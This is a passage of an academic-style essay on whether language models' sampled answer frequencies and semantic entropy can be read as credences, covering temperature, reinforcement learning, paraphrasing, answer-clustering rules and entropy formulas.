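Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, a top-p threshold of 0.9 removes the third and rescales the others to about 0.74 and 0.26. The third answer then never appears, however many samples the user draws.

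All these settings act on tokens rather than answers, so changing one can change the majority answer even though the network stays the same. Suppose a model, asked whether Fincher directed Fight Club, gives "No" a probability of 0.4 and "Yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely" 0.2 each. At temperature 1, it gives one of the three affirmative answers 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, "No" rises to 0.57 and the affirmative answers together fall to 0.43.

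### The argument from arbitrary settings

Keeling and Street use this dependence to challenge the inference from answer frequencies to credences. If a language model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, the parameters learned in training. Because the frequencies also depend on the temperature, which the user chooses, they are not a reliable guide to the credences. In the table above, the same model would count as 84%, 70% or 60% confident of A, depending on the temperature. Top-p raises the same problem, since a threshold close to zero makes almost any model look consistent.

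If the answer is a single token, anyone who knows the temperature can reverse its effect. Raising 0.84 and 0.16 to the power 0.5 and rescaling gives back 0.7 and 0.3. This doesn't work for tokens that top-p has removed, or for the "Yes" and "No" example, because the shares of 0.43 and 0.57 don't show how many wordings each answer had. Even where the correction works, someone still has to explain why 0.7 rather than 0.84 should count as the model's credence.

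Keeling and Street suggest a reason why sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is not an arbitrary choice. Developers typically train models at temperature 1, so training corrected the probabilities at that temperature whenever the model predicted badly. Other temperatures distort what the model learned. A top-p threshold of 1 removes no tokens, so it also leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Keeling and Street think that these settings deal with the distortion, but that we still need a positive reason to treat the undistorted frequencies as evidence of credences.

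The argument also assumes that temperature is not part of the model. Simmons defines a language model as a distribution paired with a sampling function, so two copies of a network that run at different temperatures would be different language models. One could then be 84% confident of A and the other 70%. This is hard to accept if confidence is a degree of belief, because the two copies have learned the same things and differ only in how a program picks their words. Keeling and Street's choice to treat temperature as separate from the model seems better for their purpose.

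### Which temperature predicts errors

Researchers who want to detect errors have usually chosen a temperature for other reasons. Kuhn and colleagues varied it on TriviaQA and found that semantic entropy had its highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. They attribute this to two competing effects. A higher temperature makes the replies more varied, so they cover more of the possible meanings, while a lower temperature makes the replies more accurate, and more accurate models are typically better at estimating uncertainty.

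Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but with a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, so even they did not use the untruncated distribution that Keeling and Street recommend. They did not notice their results depending much on such details. Later results mostly agree. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) covers a wider range, from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, the replies to a question were generally less likely to all share one meaning, but AUROC did not consistently improve, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

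AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay stable while the scores themselves change. Suppose two questions each have two possible one-token answers, and at temperature 1 the leading answer has probability 0.7 on one and 0.9 on the other. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.84 and 0.99. The order and the AUROC would stay the same, but anyone who took the shares as credences would get quite different numbers. Temperature can also change which answers pass a fixed cut-off for "certain". *HACK* (2025) reports that more of the false answers of Mistral models counted as certain at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

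The result of Kuhn and colleagues does not count directly against temperature 1, because a credence need not be the best available predictor of the believer's errors. If a weather forecaster is 90% confident of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time, a listener does better to use 70%, but the forecaster's credence is still 90%. In the same way, adjusting a model's temperature may correct for its overconfidence. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), such an adjustment made semantic entropy better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

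The best temperature can also depend on how many samples a researcher draws, which can hardly be part of what the model believes. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that when answers were chosen by voting, accuracy was often highest near temperature 1 if there were enough samples for the result of the vote to become stable. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower.

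Some researchers nevertheless write as if there were a correct amount of spread. According to *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), low temperatures understate a model's uncertainty and high ones add unrelated noise. In that study, the difference in accuracy between reasoning chains whose entropy changed steadily from step to step and other chains was 23 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1. If a middle temperature revealed the model's real uncertainty and the others obscured it, one would expect the difference to be largest there, but it was largest at 0.3.

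### Temperature 1 after reinforcement learning

The case for temperature 1 rests on how models learn to predict text. Suppose that in 70% of similar passages the next token is A and in 30% it is B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average score in training is

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.7, so training pushes the probability towards the actual frequency.

Most models that people use have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a program adjusts its weights to make highly rated replies more likely. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of the questions in a group that the model cannot tell apart, that B is right for the rest, and that a right answer earns one point. A model that answers A with probability q then earns on average

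0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1. A model at this optimum answers A every time at temperature 1, although the evidence supports A only to degree 0.7.

Developers often limit the effect with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best attainable distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(average reward / β). Starting from 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of A rises to about 0.78 if β is 1 and to 0.99 if β is 0.1. The developer's choice of β affects the spread much as the user's choice of temperature does. But the effect of β is stored in the weights, so Keeling and Street's argument about outside settings doesn't exclude it.

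It is doubtful that the model has simply become more confident, because its reason for favouring A is no better than before, and a reward for right answers does not train it to track how good that reason is. Manchingal and colleagues similarly argue that, with fine-tuning in general, a sharp distribution may reflect strong evidence for an answer, but may also be accidental, since fine-tuning can favour one answer where the training data left several open. There is some evidence that the sharpening affects content. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers removes much of the variety at the points where a chain of reasoning could branch, and that the variety lost is in meaning rather than style.

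Temperature 1 is still the setting at which the user adds no distortion to the model's probabilities. But the reason to think those probabilities might express a degree of belief was that they were estimates of what comes next, and after reinforcement learning they are no longer simply such estimates.

### What users can set and see

Only people with access to the model's output probabilities can follow this recommendation, and the provider of a commercial model can change what it reveals. GPT-4's output probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but available by the time they published in 2024. Access can also be partial, as in the stored replies behind *From Tokens to Semantics*, which contain at most five candidate tokens for each step. That is enough to read the probabilities of most one-token answers directly, and in that study most of the benefit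 came from the first two or three candidates. A user who receives only text has to sample. If the provider also sets the temperature without disclosing it, the user cannot tell whether an answer that makes up 84% of the samples had a probability of 0.84 or a probability of 0.7 that the provider sharpened.

### Changing the seed and changing the wording

Answers can vary for reasons other than the draw. Ou and colleagues distinguish four sources of variation: the input, the model's parameters, its token probabilities and the procedure for picking tokens. In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the random seed, which determines the random numbers used in sampling. As an extension, they suggested rephrasing the question, which they compared to cross-examination.

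Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested both kinds of variation on the same models. In one condition, the model answered an unchanged question five times with different seeds. In the other, GPT-5-nano wrote five paraphrases of the question and the model answered each by greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling. The researchers then computed semantic entropy in both conditions and measured how well it predicted errors. These are the AUROCs:

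| Questions | Model | Five seeds | Five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.533 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.383 | 0.334 |

On trivia, varying the seed was slightly more informative than varying the wording for Llama, but varying the wording was much more informative for the larger Gemma model. Within the Gemma family, seeds predicted errors better at 1 billion parameters and paraphrases predicted them better at 12 and 27 billion, though neither score changed steadily with size. If larger models tend to give the same answer until someone rewords the question, repeating one prompt will make them look more certain than they are. This evidence comes from only one family of models, however, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) also found no consistent ranking. On one of its measures,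 the order of resampling and paraphrasing reversed between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

Neither method worked on the maths problems, perhaps partly because Taparia and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it shared enough of its word sequence with the reference answer. That is a poor test for arithmetic, where a single digit can make an answer wrong.

The two kinds of variation also carry partly separate information. Taparia and colleagues sorted the trivia questions by whether each kind was low, moderate or high. The model failed on 17% of the questions where both were low and on 83% of those where both were high.

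*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) makes a stronger claim for paraphrasing. It proposes decoding each paraphrase greedily and taking the share of the most common answer, which is self-consistency with different wordings instead of different seeds. Since this involves no sampling, any remaining variation must come from the model rather than the random seed. That is true, but variation between seeds also comes from the model, because the network's probabilities determine how often each answer appears, even though the seed determines which one appears on a given occasion.

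Even a meaningless change to the prompt can vary a model's output about as much as sampling does. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of models that judge whether content breaks a safety policy, added a string of 64 random characters to the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Under greedy decoding, the output varied about as much as it does with sampling at a temperature of about 0.5. The researchers preferred random strings to paraphrases for this task because the exact wording of a policy can legitimately decide a case, so it may be unclear whether a verdict that changes after a paraphrase is inconsistent or is a correct response to a slightly different question.

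For factual questions, there is usually no reason to trust one wording more than another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but that in many other cases the reverse happens. The argument from arbitrary settings has a reply in the case of temperature, because training singles out temperature 1, but training does not single out one way of asking who directed *Fight Club*. If the model names Fincher in 95% of replies to one wording and 85% of replies to another, a researcher could report the average, 90%, but that figure depends on which paraphrases the researcher happened to include. Keeling and Street accept that repeated questioning might be extended to cover different wordings, but say that anyone who does so would need a separate reason to think the result reveals a credence.

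## How the definition of the same answer changes the result

Changing the rule for which answers count as the same can change the score as much as rewording the question does, even though the model's answers stay the same. Semantic entropy needs an equivalence relation, which Liang and colleagues describe as the strongest assumption any of these methods makes about how answers are related. Ordinary answers often don't satisfy it, and the classifiers that compare them also make mistakes.

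### The entailment test and its errors

In the test that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, an answer joins a cluster only if the classifier DeBERTa labels it and the cluster's first member as entailing each other. Suppose the question is "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" and the first answer is "1 October 1998". That answer entails "1998", but the year alone doesn't entail the full date, so DeBERTa should label that direction "neutral" and "1998" should start its own cluster. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses this test, comparing each answer with one representative per cluster.

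Kuhn and colleagues believed they were the first to group a model's answers like this, so they checked the classifier by hand. They labelled 300 samples from each of their two question sets, and DeBERTa agreed with their labels on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA (95.3% in their appendix). Grouping each set of answers takes several comparisons, so the chance of at least one error is higher for a set than for a single comparison. If ten answers need nine comparisons and each has an independent 92.7% chance of being right, all nine are right only about half the time. The errors are probably concentrated on difficult questions, which would leave more sets without errors than this calculation suggests.

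A single classifier error can change the entropy considerably. If nine replies mean Paris and one means London, the entropy is 0.33 nats. It rises to 0.64 nats if the classifier wrongly separates one Paris reply from the others, and falls to zero if it wrongly groups the London reply with the Paris replies.

DeBERTa's accuracy also depends on how the answers were sampled. At a temperature of 1.5, many of the model's answers on CoQA were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 100 comparisons of such answers and found that DeBERTa was right on only 61%. So a high temperature makes the answers vary more and also makes that variation harder to measure.

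Later checks found that entailment models sometimes merge answers that differ in meaning and sometimes split answers that share one. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found a strong tendency to split answers that differ only in length. They collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore look uncertain only because its answers vary in length.

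Researchers never observe the meanings of answers, only a judge's verdicts on pairs of them. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that when the judge's error rates differ between pairs, this changes how fast the best possible estimate improves with more samples, even if the researcher knows every error rate.

Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models and chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments. Its judgements agreed well with those of human raters, and using them also detected errors well. For the biographies they used DeBERTa instead, because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data. They were choosing a model partly by how well the final score predicted errors, which is sensible for an error detector but doesn't test whether two answers mean the same.

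### One launch date, two entropies

Even a judge that made no mistakes would need a standard for which answers count as the same. Suppose a model answers the BSkyB question ten times, giving "1 October 1998" four times, "1998" three times, "October 1998" twice and "1999" once.

Under strict equivalence, none of these four answers matches another, because the day entails the month and the year but not the other way round. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

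H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

and the largest cluster holds 40% of the replies. If answers match whenever they give the same year, there are two clusters, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.33 nats and the largest share is 90%. The same ten replies make the model look either torn between four answers or nearly sure of one.

In an example reported by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the printed answers from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gives the date as 1998 and two give it as 1 October 1998. Their program put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation, while naive entropy, which ignores meaning, did not. They say the distinction would be right in some contexts but probably doesn't matter here, so clustering takes "context and judgement".

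GPT-4 also has to decide whether two answers are the same when it marks the model's answers against a reference. If it accepts "1998" for "1 October 1998" and the clustering program does not, the model gets a high entropy on a question it answered correctly. This difference in standards lowers the AUROC, regardless of what the model knew about BSkyB.

Counting dates in the same year as the same answer is not always better. A model that named ten different days in 1998 would then have an entropy of zero, even though it would be guessing the day.

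### Looser rules and the order of the answers

"Same year" is an equivalence relation because it assigns each answer one value, the year, and matches answers whose values are equal. Any rule of this form is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. But someone has to know that the year is the value to extract, and an answer such as "the late 1990s" doesn't give a single year. A program that has to handle any question needs a more general rule, and an obvious candidate is to match two answers if they do not contradict each other.

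This rule is not transitive. "1 October 1998" is consistent with "1998", and so is "12 May 1998", but the two dates contradict each other. Suppose that a model gives the October date four times, the May date three times and "1998" three times, and that each answer joins the first cluster whose first member it matches. The result depends on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Cluster sizes | Entropy in nats |
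|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 10 | 0 |
| "1 October 1998" | 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| "12 May 1998" | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |

If the order is random, there is a 30% chance that "1998" comes first and that the score shows no disagreement at all.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a rule that can cause the same problem. DeBERTa misses slightly more real matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they let two answers match if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Both dates entail "1998", so "1998" would match each of them.

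The strict test is transitive in theory, but a classifier's judgments may not be. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that DeBERTa sometimes treats answers that are not quite equivalent as equivalent, and that the clusters might then depend on the order of comparison. They found no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, later found that DeBERTa's entailment labels were transitive in 97.0% of cases and that its contradiction labels were the same in both directions in 92.8%. Order dependence is therefore probably a minor source of error for short factual answers under the strict test, but it becomes serious when researchers loosen the rule.

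One remedy is to make the relation transitive. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, does this by linking answers that entail each other and merging all answers connected by a chain of links. The order of the answers no longer affects the clusters, but a chain can join answers that don't match. If the link were "does not contradict", "1998" would always put the October and May dates in one cluster. *HEDGE* limits such merging by requiring entailment in both directions and filtering out contradictions.

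### Degrees of similarity

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, gave up clusters altogether. They objected that an equivalence relation separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their score uses a table of similarities, K, which has a row and a column for each answer. They scale the table so that its diagonal sums to 1 and compute

KLE = −Tr(K log K) = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …)

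Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the λs are the eigenvalues of K. They are never negative and sum to 1, so the score is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of cluster probabilities.

For two answers with similarity s, the table has 1/2 in each diagonal cell and s/2 in the other two, so its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between two clusters. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33 nats, and identical answers (s = 1) give zero.

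In the version that performed best, the similarities come from DeBERTa's labels. Each direction of a comparison adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, which gives every pair of answers a weight W between 0 and 2. The table is then

K = exp(−tL), with L = D − W

where D is a diagonal table of the row sums of W, and t controls how far similarity spreads through the network of answers. Mathematicians call this a heat kernel, because the same formula describes heat spreading between connected points.

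With the default t of 0.3 and a classifier that makes no mistakes, the ten BSkyB answers score about 0.76 nats, between the 1.28 of strict equivalence and the 0.33 of "same year". The scales differ slightly, since ten identical answers would score about 0.15 on this one rather than zero. Nikitin and colleagues also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their score. If answers are completely similar within each cluster and not at all similar between clusters, a suitably weighted K gives exactly the semantic entropy.

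They tested 12 models on five sets of questions, and the new score generally beat semantic entropy. These are the AUROCs for the two largest models:

| Questions | Llama 2 70B Chat, semantic entropy | Llama 2 70B Chat, KLE | Falcon 40B Instruct, semantic entropy | Falcon 40B Instruct, KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (life sciences) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
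| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP (elementary maths) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The score did not help Falcon on Natural Questions and barely helped it on TriviaQA. Overall, its advantage was large for instruction-tuned models and marginal for base models. Nikitin and colleagues attribute the advantage to answers that are similar but not strictly equal, which semantic entropy puts in separate clusters.

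With this improvement, however, the method no longer assigns a credence to each answer, such as 40% or 90% to "1998", because the eigenvalues describe the whole table.

### Clusters from embeddings

A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that works like coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings should lie close together, so a program can cluster them by distance without testing for entailment. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, by Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), the program picks a few actual answers as centres, assigns every other answer to the nearest centre, and tries different numbers of centres. It rejects groupings with a loose cluster and favours compact clusters that lie far apart. It then computes entropy from the clusters as before.

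Raveendran and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on the five kinds of questions in the table above. They report competitive results, with improvements in several settings and little loss in the others. They stress the benefit of letting a user inspect the clusters and see which answer is at the centre of each. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a human rater's groups with those produced by a language model judging entailment and by an embedding method. Entailment was closer to the human's groups on four of six measures and embeddings on the other two, so neither was consistently closer.

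However, embeddings can rate contradictory answers as similar. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, as in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". A general-purpose encoder gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.91, because nearly all the words were the same.

They therefore trained an encoder for this task. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question several times, and another model marked each answer right or wrong. Training moved right answers closer together and further from wrong ones. The trained encoder also groups wrong answers that agree. For example, it gave two phrasings of the claim that Madrid is the capital of France a similarity of 0.98.

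Hoche and colleagues then swapped the comparison rule in existing scores and left the rest of each calculation unchanged. They used 18 combinations of model and question set, half of them with questions about images. These are the mean AUROCs:

| Score | Entailment classifier | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| KLE with the heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |

In these experiments, the definition of sameness mattered more than the formula applied after it. Replacing the comparison rule raised semantic entropy by 0.116, while keeping the old rule and switching from semantic entropy to KLE added 0.067.

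The gain may be larger here than it would be elsewhere, because the entailment version was unusually weak. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.577, while Nikitin and colleagues got 0.77 and 0.79 using larger models and the same kind of classifier. DeBERTa may have classified the answers in this experiment especially poorly.

The training also treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning, which is wrong for questions with several different correct answers. If the marker accepts both "1998" and "1 October 1998", the encoder learns to group them together. Its groups will then tend to match those of a similar marker in the evaluation, which removes the mismatch that spoiled the BSkyB case. This improves error detection, but the standard for sameness comes from the marker rather than from the model that gave the answers.

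### Dividing an answer between clusters

Another way to handle borderline cases is to let an answer belong partly to several clusters. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) forms clusters from embeddings and measures how similar each answer is to the centre of every cluster. It then rescales these similarities to sum to 1 and uses them as the answer's degrees of membership.

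In one example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. Ordinary clustering gives these answers shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Partial membership changes the shares to 0.87 and 0.13, which raises the entropy from 47% of its maximum to about 55%. A further adjustment for loose or small clusters raises it to 62%, above the cut-off of 58%, so the system withholds the wrong answer.

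The example assumes embeddings that encoders may not produce. The formula converts a cosine similarity c (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) into (1 + c)/2 before rescaling. To get 0.87 and 0.13, the embeddings of the Sydney and Canberra answers would need a similarity of about −0.92. Hoche and colleagues measured 0.91 for contradictory answers. At that similarity, every Sydney reply would count as 51% Sydney and 49% Canberra, and the nine-to-one majority would become an almost even split.

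Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of token probabilities. Token entropy is a weak baseline because it ignores meaning. They also marked an answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the reference answer, so a fault in the encoder could affect both the score and the marking.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, adopted partial membership partly to remove order dependence. They link every pair of answers with a weight that is high only if the embeddings are close and each answer entails the other. They then compute all the memberships at once from the whole network, so no answer has to come first. They report more stable estimates on question-answering tasks, especially with few samples or unreliable similarity judgments.

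### Answers that contain other answers

Some of the BSkyB answers entail others, which matters more here than their similarity. Dong and colleagues record these entailments. They form clusters by the strict test, then draw an arrow from each cluster to every cluster it entails. "1 October 1998" points to "October 1998" and "1998", while "1999" has no arrows. They then add the probability of the general answers to that of the most specific answers that entail them. "1 October 1998" therefore has a total of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, "1999" stays at 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as under "same year".

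A second step multiplies this entropy by one plus the proportion of the remaining answers that contradict each other. The two dates here contradict each other, so the score doubles from 0.33 to about 0.65.

The method also handles the October and May dates. The three replies of "1998" count toward both dates, which gives totals of 0.7 and 0.6. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.54 and 0.46, and the entropy is 0.69 nats regardless of the order of the answers.

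Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their score had the best average rank, and its AUROC was up to 7.1% higher than that of semantic entropy. As one would expect, the gains were largest on questions whose answers were logically related in this way.

As a measure of credence, though, the calculation oddly moves probability toward the more specific answer. If a model says "1998" nine times and "1 October 1998" once, the specific date gets a probability of 1, although the model named it only once. By the laws of probability, a specific claim can never be more probable than a general claim it entails.

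It makes more sense to count upwards, from specific dates to less specific ones, since every reply of "1 October 1998" also supports 1998. In the original set of ten, 90% of the replies entail that the launch was in 1998, 60% that it was in October 1998 and 40% that it was on 1 October. These figures don't have to sum to 100%, because the three claims can all be true, and they don't depend on how the answers are clustered. The remaining replies for 1998 leave the day open, so the sample supports anything from 40% to 90% for 1 October, and the method of Dong and colleagues assigns it 90%.

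### Whose grouping is it?

Because dispersion is meant to measure what a model believes, researchers might want to use the model's own hidden states to decide which answers are the same. Hoche and colleagues found that these states had an average similarity of 0.87 for pairs with different meanings, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." Scores based on hidden states had a mean AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.68 for scores based on a general-purpose encoder.

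This is weak evidence that the model has no grouping of its own. The comparison covers everything in the hidden states, including the ending the two sentences share. A model may still represent Paris and Madrid quite differently in some other respect, and would presumably write different things about the two cities afterwards.

Another option is to have the model itself compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues list LLaMA 2, which they tested, among the models that could judge entailment. Liang and colleagues describe a method that turns the clusters into the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the model's probabilities for them, but this requires the clusters to exist already. Neither approach would resolve the BSkyB case. A competent model would correctly classify "1 October 1998" as entailing "1998" but not the reverse, which leaves open whether the two should count as the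 same answer.

The opposing view is that the question and the asker's purpose determine what counts as the same answer. Someone setting a quiz may want only the year, while a lawyer working out when a contract expired needs the day. They can give the same model the same prompt and reasonably group its answers differently. Kuhn and colleagues lean this way when they set aside disputes about the nature of meaning, arguing that many of them do not matter for a specific model and use. They advise care when comparing very different models and contexts.

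Some experimental evidence supports including the question when comparing answers. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without showing it the question, the mean AUROC of one score fell from 0.759 to 0.742. The fall was small, but it occurred in all 18 combinations of model and question set.

Researchers' practice also fits the second view, since they often choose the grouping that best predicts errors. *HEDGE* tunes its similarity threshold to maximise AUROC. Raveendran and colleagues tune theirs separately for each model and question set, and got stricter limits for Falcon than for LLaMA 2 Chat. The same ten answers could therefore form different clusters depending on which model wrote them. Adjusting the threshold this way is reasonable for an error detector, but it would be strange if the clusters were meant to show what either model believes.

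A defender of the first view can accept all this about entropy and still hold that credences do not depend on the asker. A person who is 60% sure that the launch was on 1 October 1998, and 30% sure that it was on some other day that year, is 90% sure that it was in 1998, whether a quizmaster or a lawyer asks. The asker's purpose only determines which of these credences the asker needs to know.

This reply seems right about people, and it shows that the choice of grouping is a more serious problem for entropy than for credence. The entropy of the model's answers about the launch date depends on how they are grouped. A credence attaches to one proposition, so it is enough to know which answers entail that proposition and which rule it out. But the reply depends on the person already having a credence for each day, and the sampled answers do not show whether the model has such credences. Half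 of the ten answers put the launch in 1998 without naming the day. To learn more, a researcher would have to ask for the exact date, and the answers to that question would have their own distribution.

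## How clusters are reduced to one number

After a program sorts the sampled answers into clusters, a formula turns the clusters into a score. The formula for semantic entropy changed between 2023 and 2024, and its versions can give very different numbers for the same answers. Small samples also introduce error, and even a perfectly estimated entropy is not a degree of belief in any answer.

### Three formulas for semantic entropy

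Suppose a model answers "Who directed Fight Club?" three times, with "David Fincher", "It was David Fincher" and "Quentin Tarantino", and that these strings have probabilities of 0.50, 0.22 and 0.08. The Fincher cluster then has a probability of 0.72 and the Tarantino cluster 0.08. The remaining 0.20 belongs to replies that were not sampled.

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the cluster probabilities:

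SE ≈ −(log p(C₁) + log p(C₂) + … + log p(Cₖ)) / k

where k is the number of clusters. In the example this gives −(ln 0.72 + ln 0.08)/2, or about 1.43 nats. No distribution over two answers has an entropy that high, since the maximum is 0.69.

Entropy is the average of −log p over the model's possible answers, weighted by how often the model gives each one. Averaging −log p over random draws from the model therefore gives an unbiased estimate, provided that the probabilities are known. Kuhn and colleagues base their formula on this average but count each cluster once, however many replies it holds. Rare answers have a large −log p, so giving them the same weight as common ones inflates the score, although Kuhn and colleagues call the formula unbiased.

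Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, after inspecting the 2023 code. The formula would be correct if the clusters were random draws from the answer distribution, but the model produces only replies, and the clusters are a list of the meanings found among them.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues instead rescaled the cluster probabilities to sum to 1 and weighted each logarithm by the result:

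P(Cᵢ) = p(Cᵢ) / (p(C₁) + … + p(Cₖ))

SE ≈ −(P(C₁) log P(C₁) + … + P(Cₖ) log P(Cₖ))

The probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08 become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. This version doesn't treat the clusters as random draws, but it ignores the missing 0.20. The discrete version, which uses the clusters' shares of 2/3 and 1/3, gives 0.64 nats.

The last two figures differ so much mainly because there are only three replies. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weighted and discrete versions detect errors about equally well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found that with ten samples, both versions assign nearly identical probabilities to the clusters on average.

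Correcting the weights helps more on some datasets than on others. Aichberger and colleagues compared the 2023 formula with a properly weighted one, using ten replies per question from the OPT models that Kuhn and colleagues had tested. For the largest model, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA, the only two datasets Kuhn and colleagues had used. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences, it raised the AUROC from 0.438, which is worse than guessing, to 0.864.

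Aichberger and colleagues got their best results by combining the two formulas, with rescaled probabilities as the weights and the original probabilities inside the logarithms. In the Fincher example this gives 0.55 nats, 0.22 more than using rescaled probabilities throughout. The difference is −ln 0.80, a penalty that grows as the sampled replies cover less of the total probability.

### Length normalisation

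The example used the plain probability of each reply, but Farquhar and colleagues, and in some cases Kuhn and colleagues, first adjusted it for length. Long replies have low probabilities, so they contribute more to the entropy. Length normalisation replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

exp((log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N)) / N)

Length normalisation can change which answer looks most likely. Suppose that "Paris" is a single token with probability 0.5, and that "I believe that it is London" has six tokens with probability 0.7 each. The plain probabilities are 0.5 and 0.12, so the model writes the Paris reply about four times as often. After normalisation, the figures are 0.5 and 0.7, so London looks more likely. The two figures add up to 1.2, which is why Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster probabilities afterwards.

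Kuhn and colleagues interpret the adjustment as assuming that a reply's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They say this is sometimes roughly true, but that longer replies can be more uncertain, for example when the right answer is usually short. In their experiments, the adjustment made a large difference on CoQA, which has both short and long answers, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short. Both teams write that the adjustment has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

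Length normalisation is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a credence. Farquhar and colleagues say that the discrete version of semantic entropy converges to the weighted one as the number of samples grows. But each cluster's share of the samples converges to its probability under the model, so in general the two versions can agree in the limit only without length normalisation. With it, the weighted version estimates the entropy of a distribution that the model doesn't sample from.

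### What ten samples miss

If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.8, the chance that ten samples all give it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The discrete entropy is then zero, although the true entropy is 0.50 nats if there is one rival answer and more if there are several. The chance of such a false zero depends heavily on the number of samples:

| Probability of the top answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
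|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
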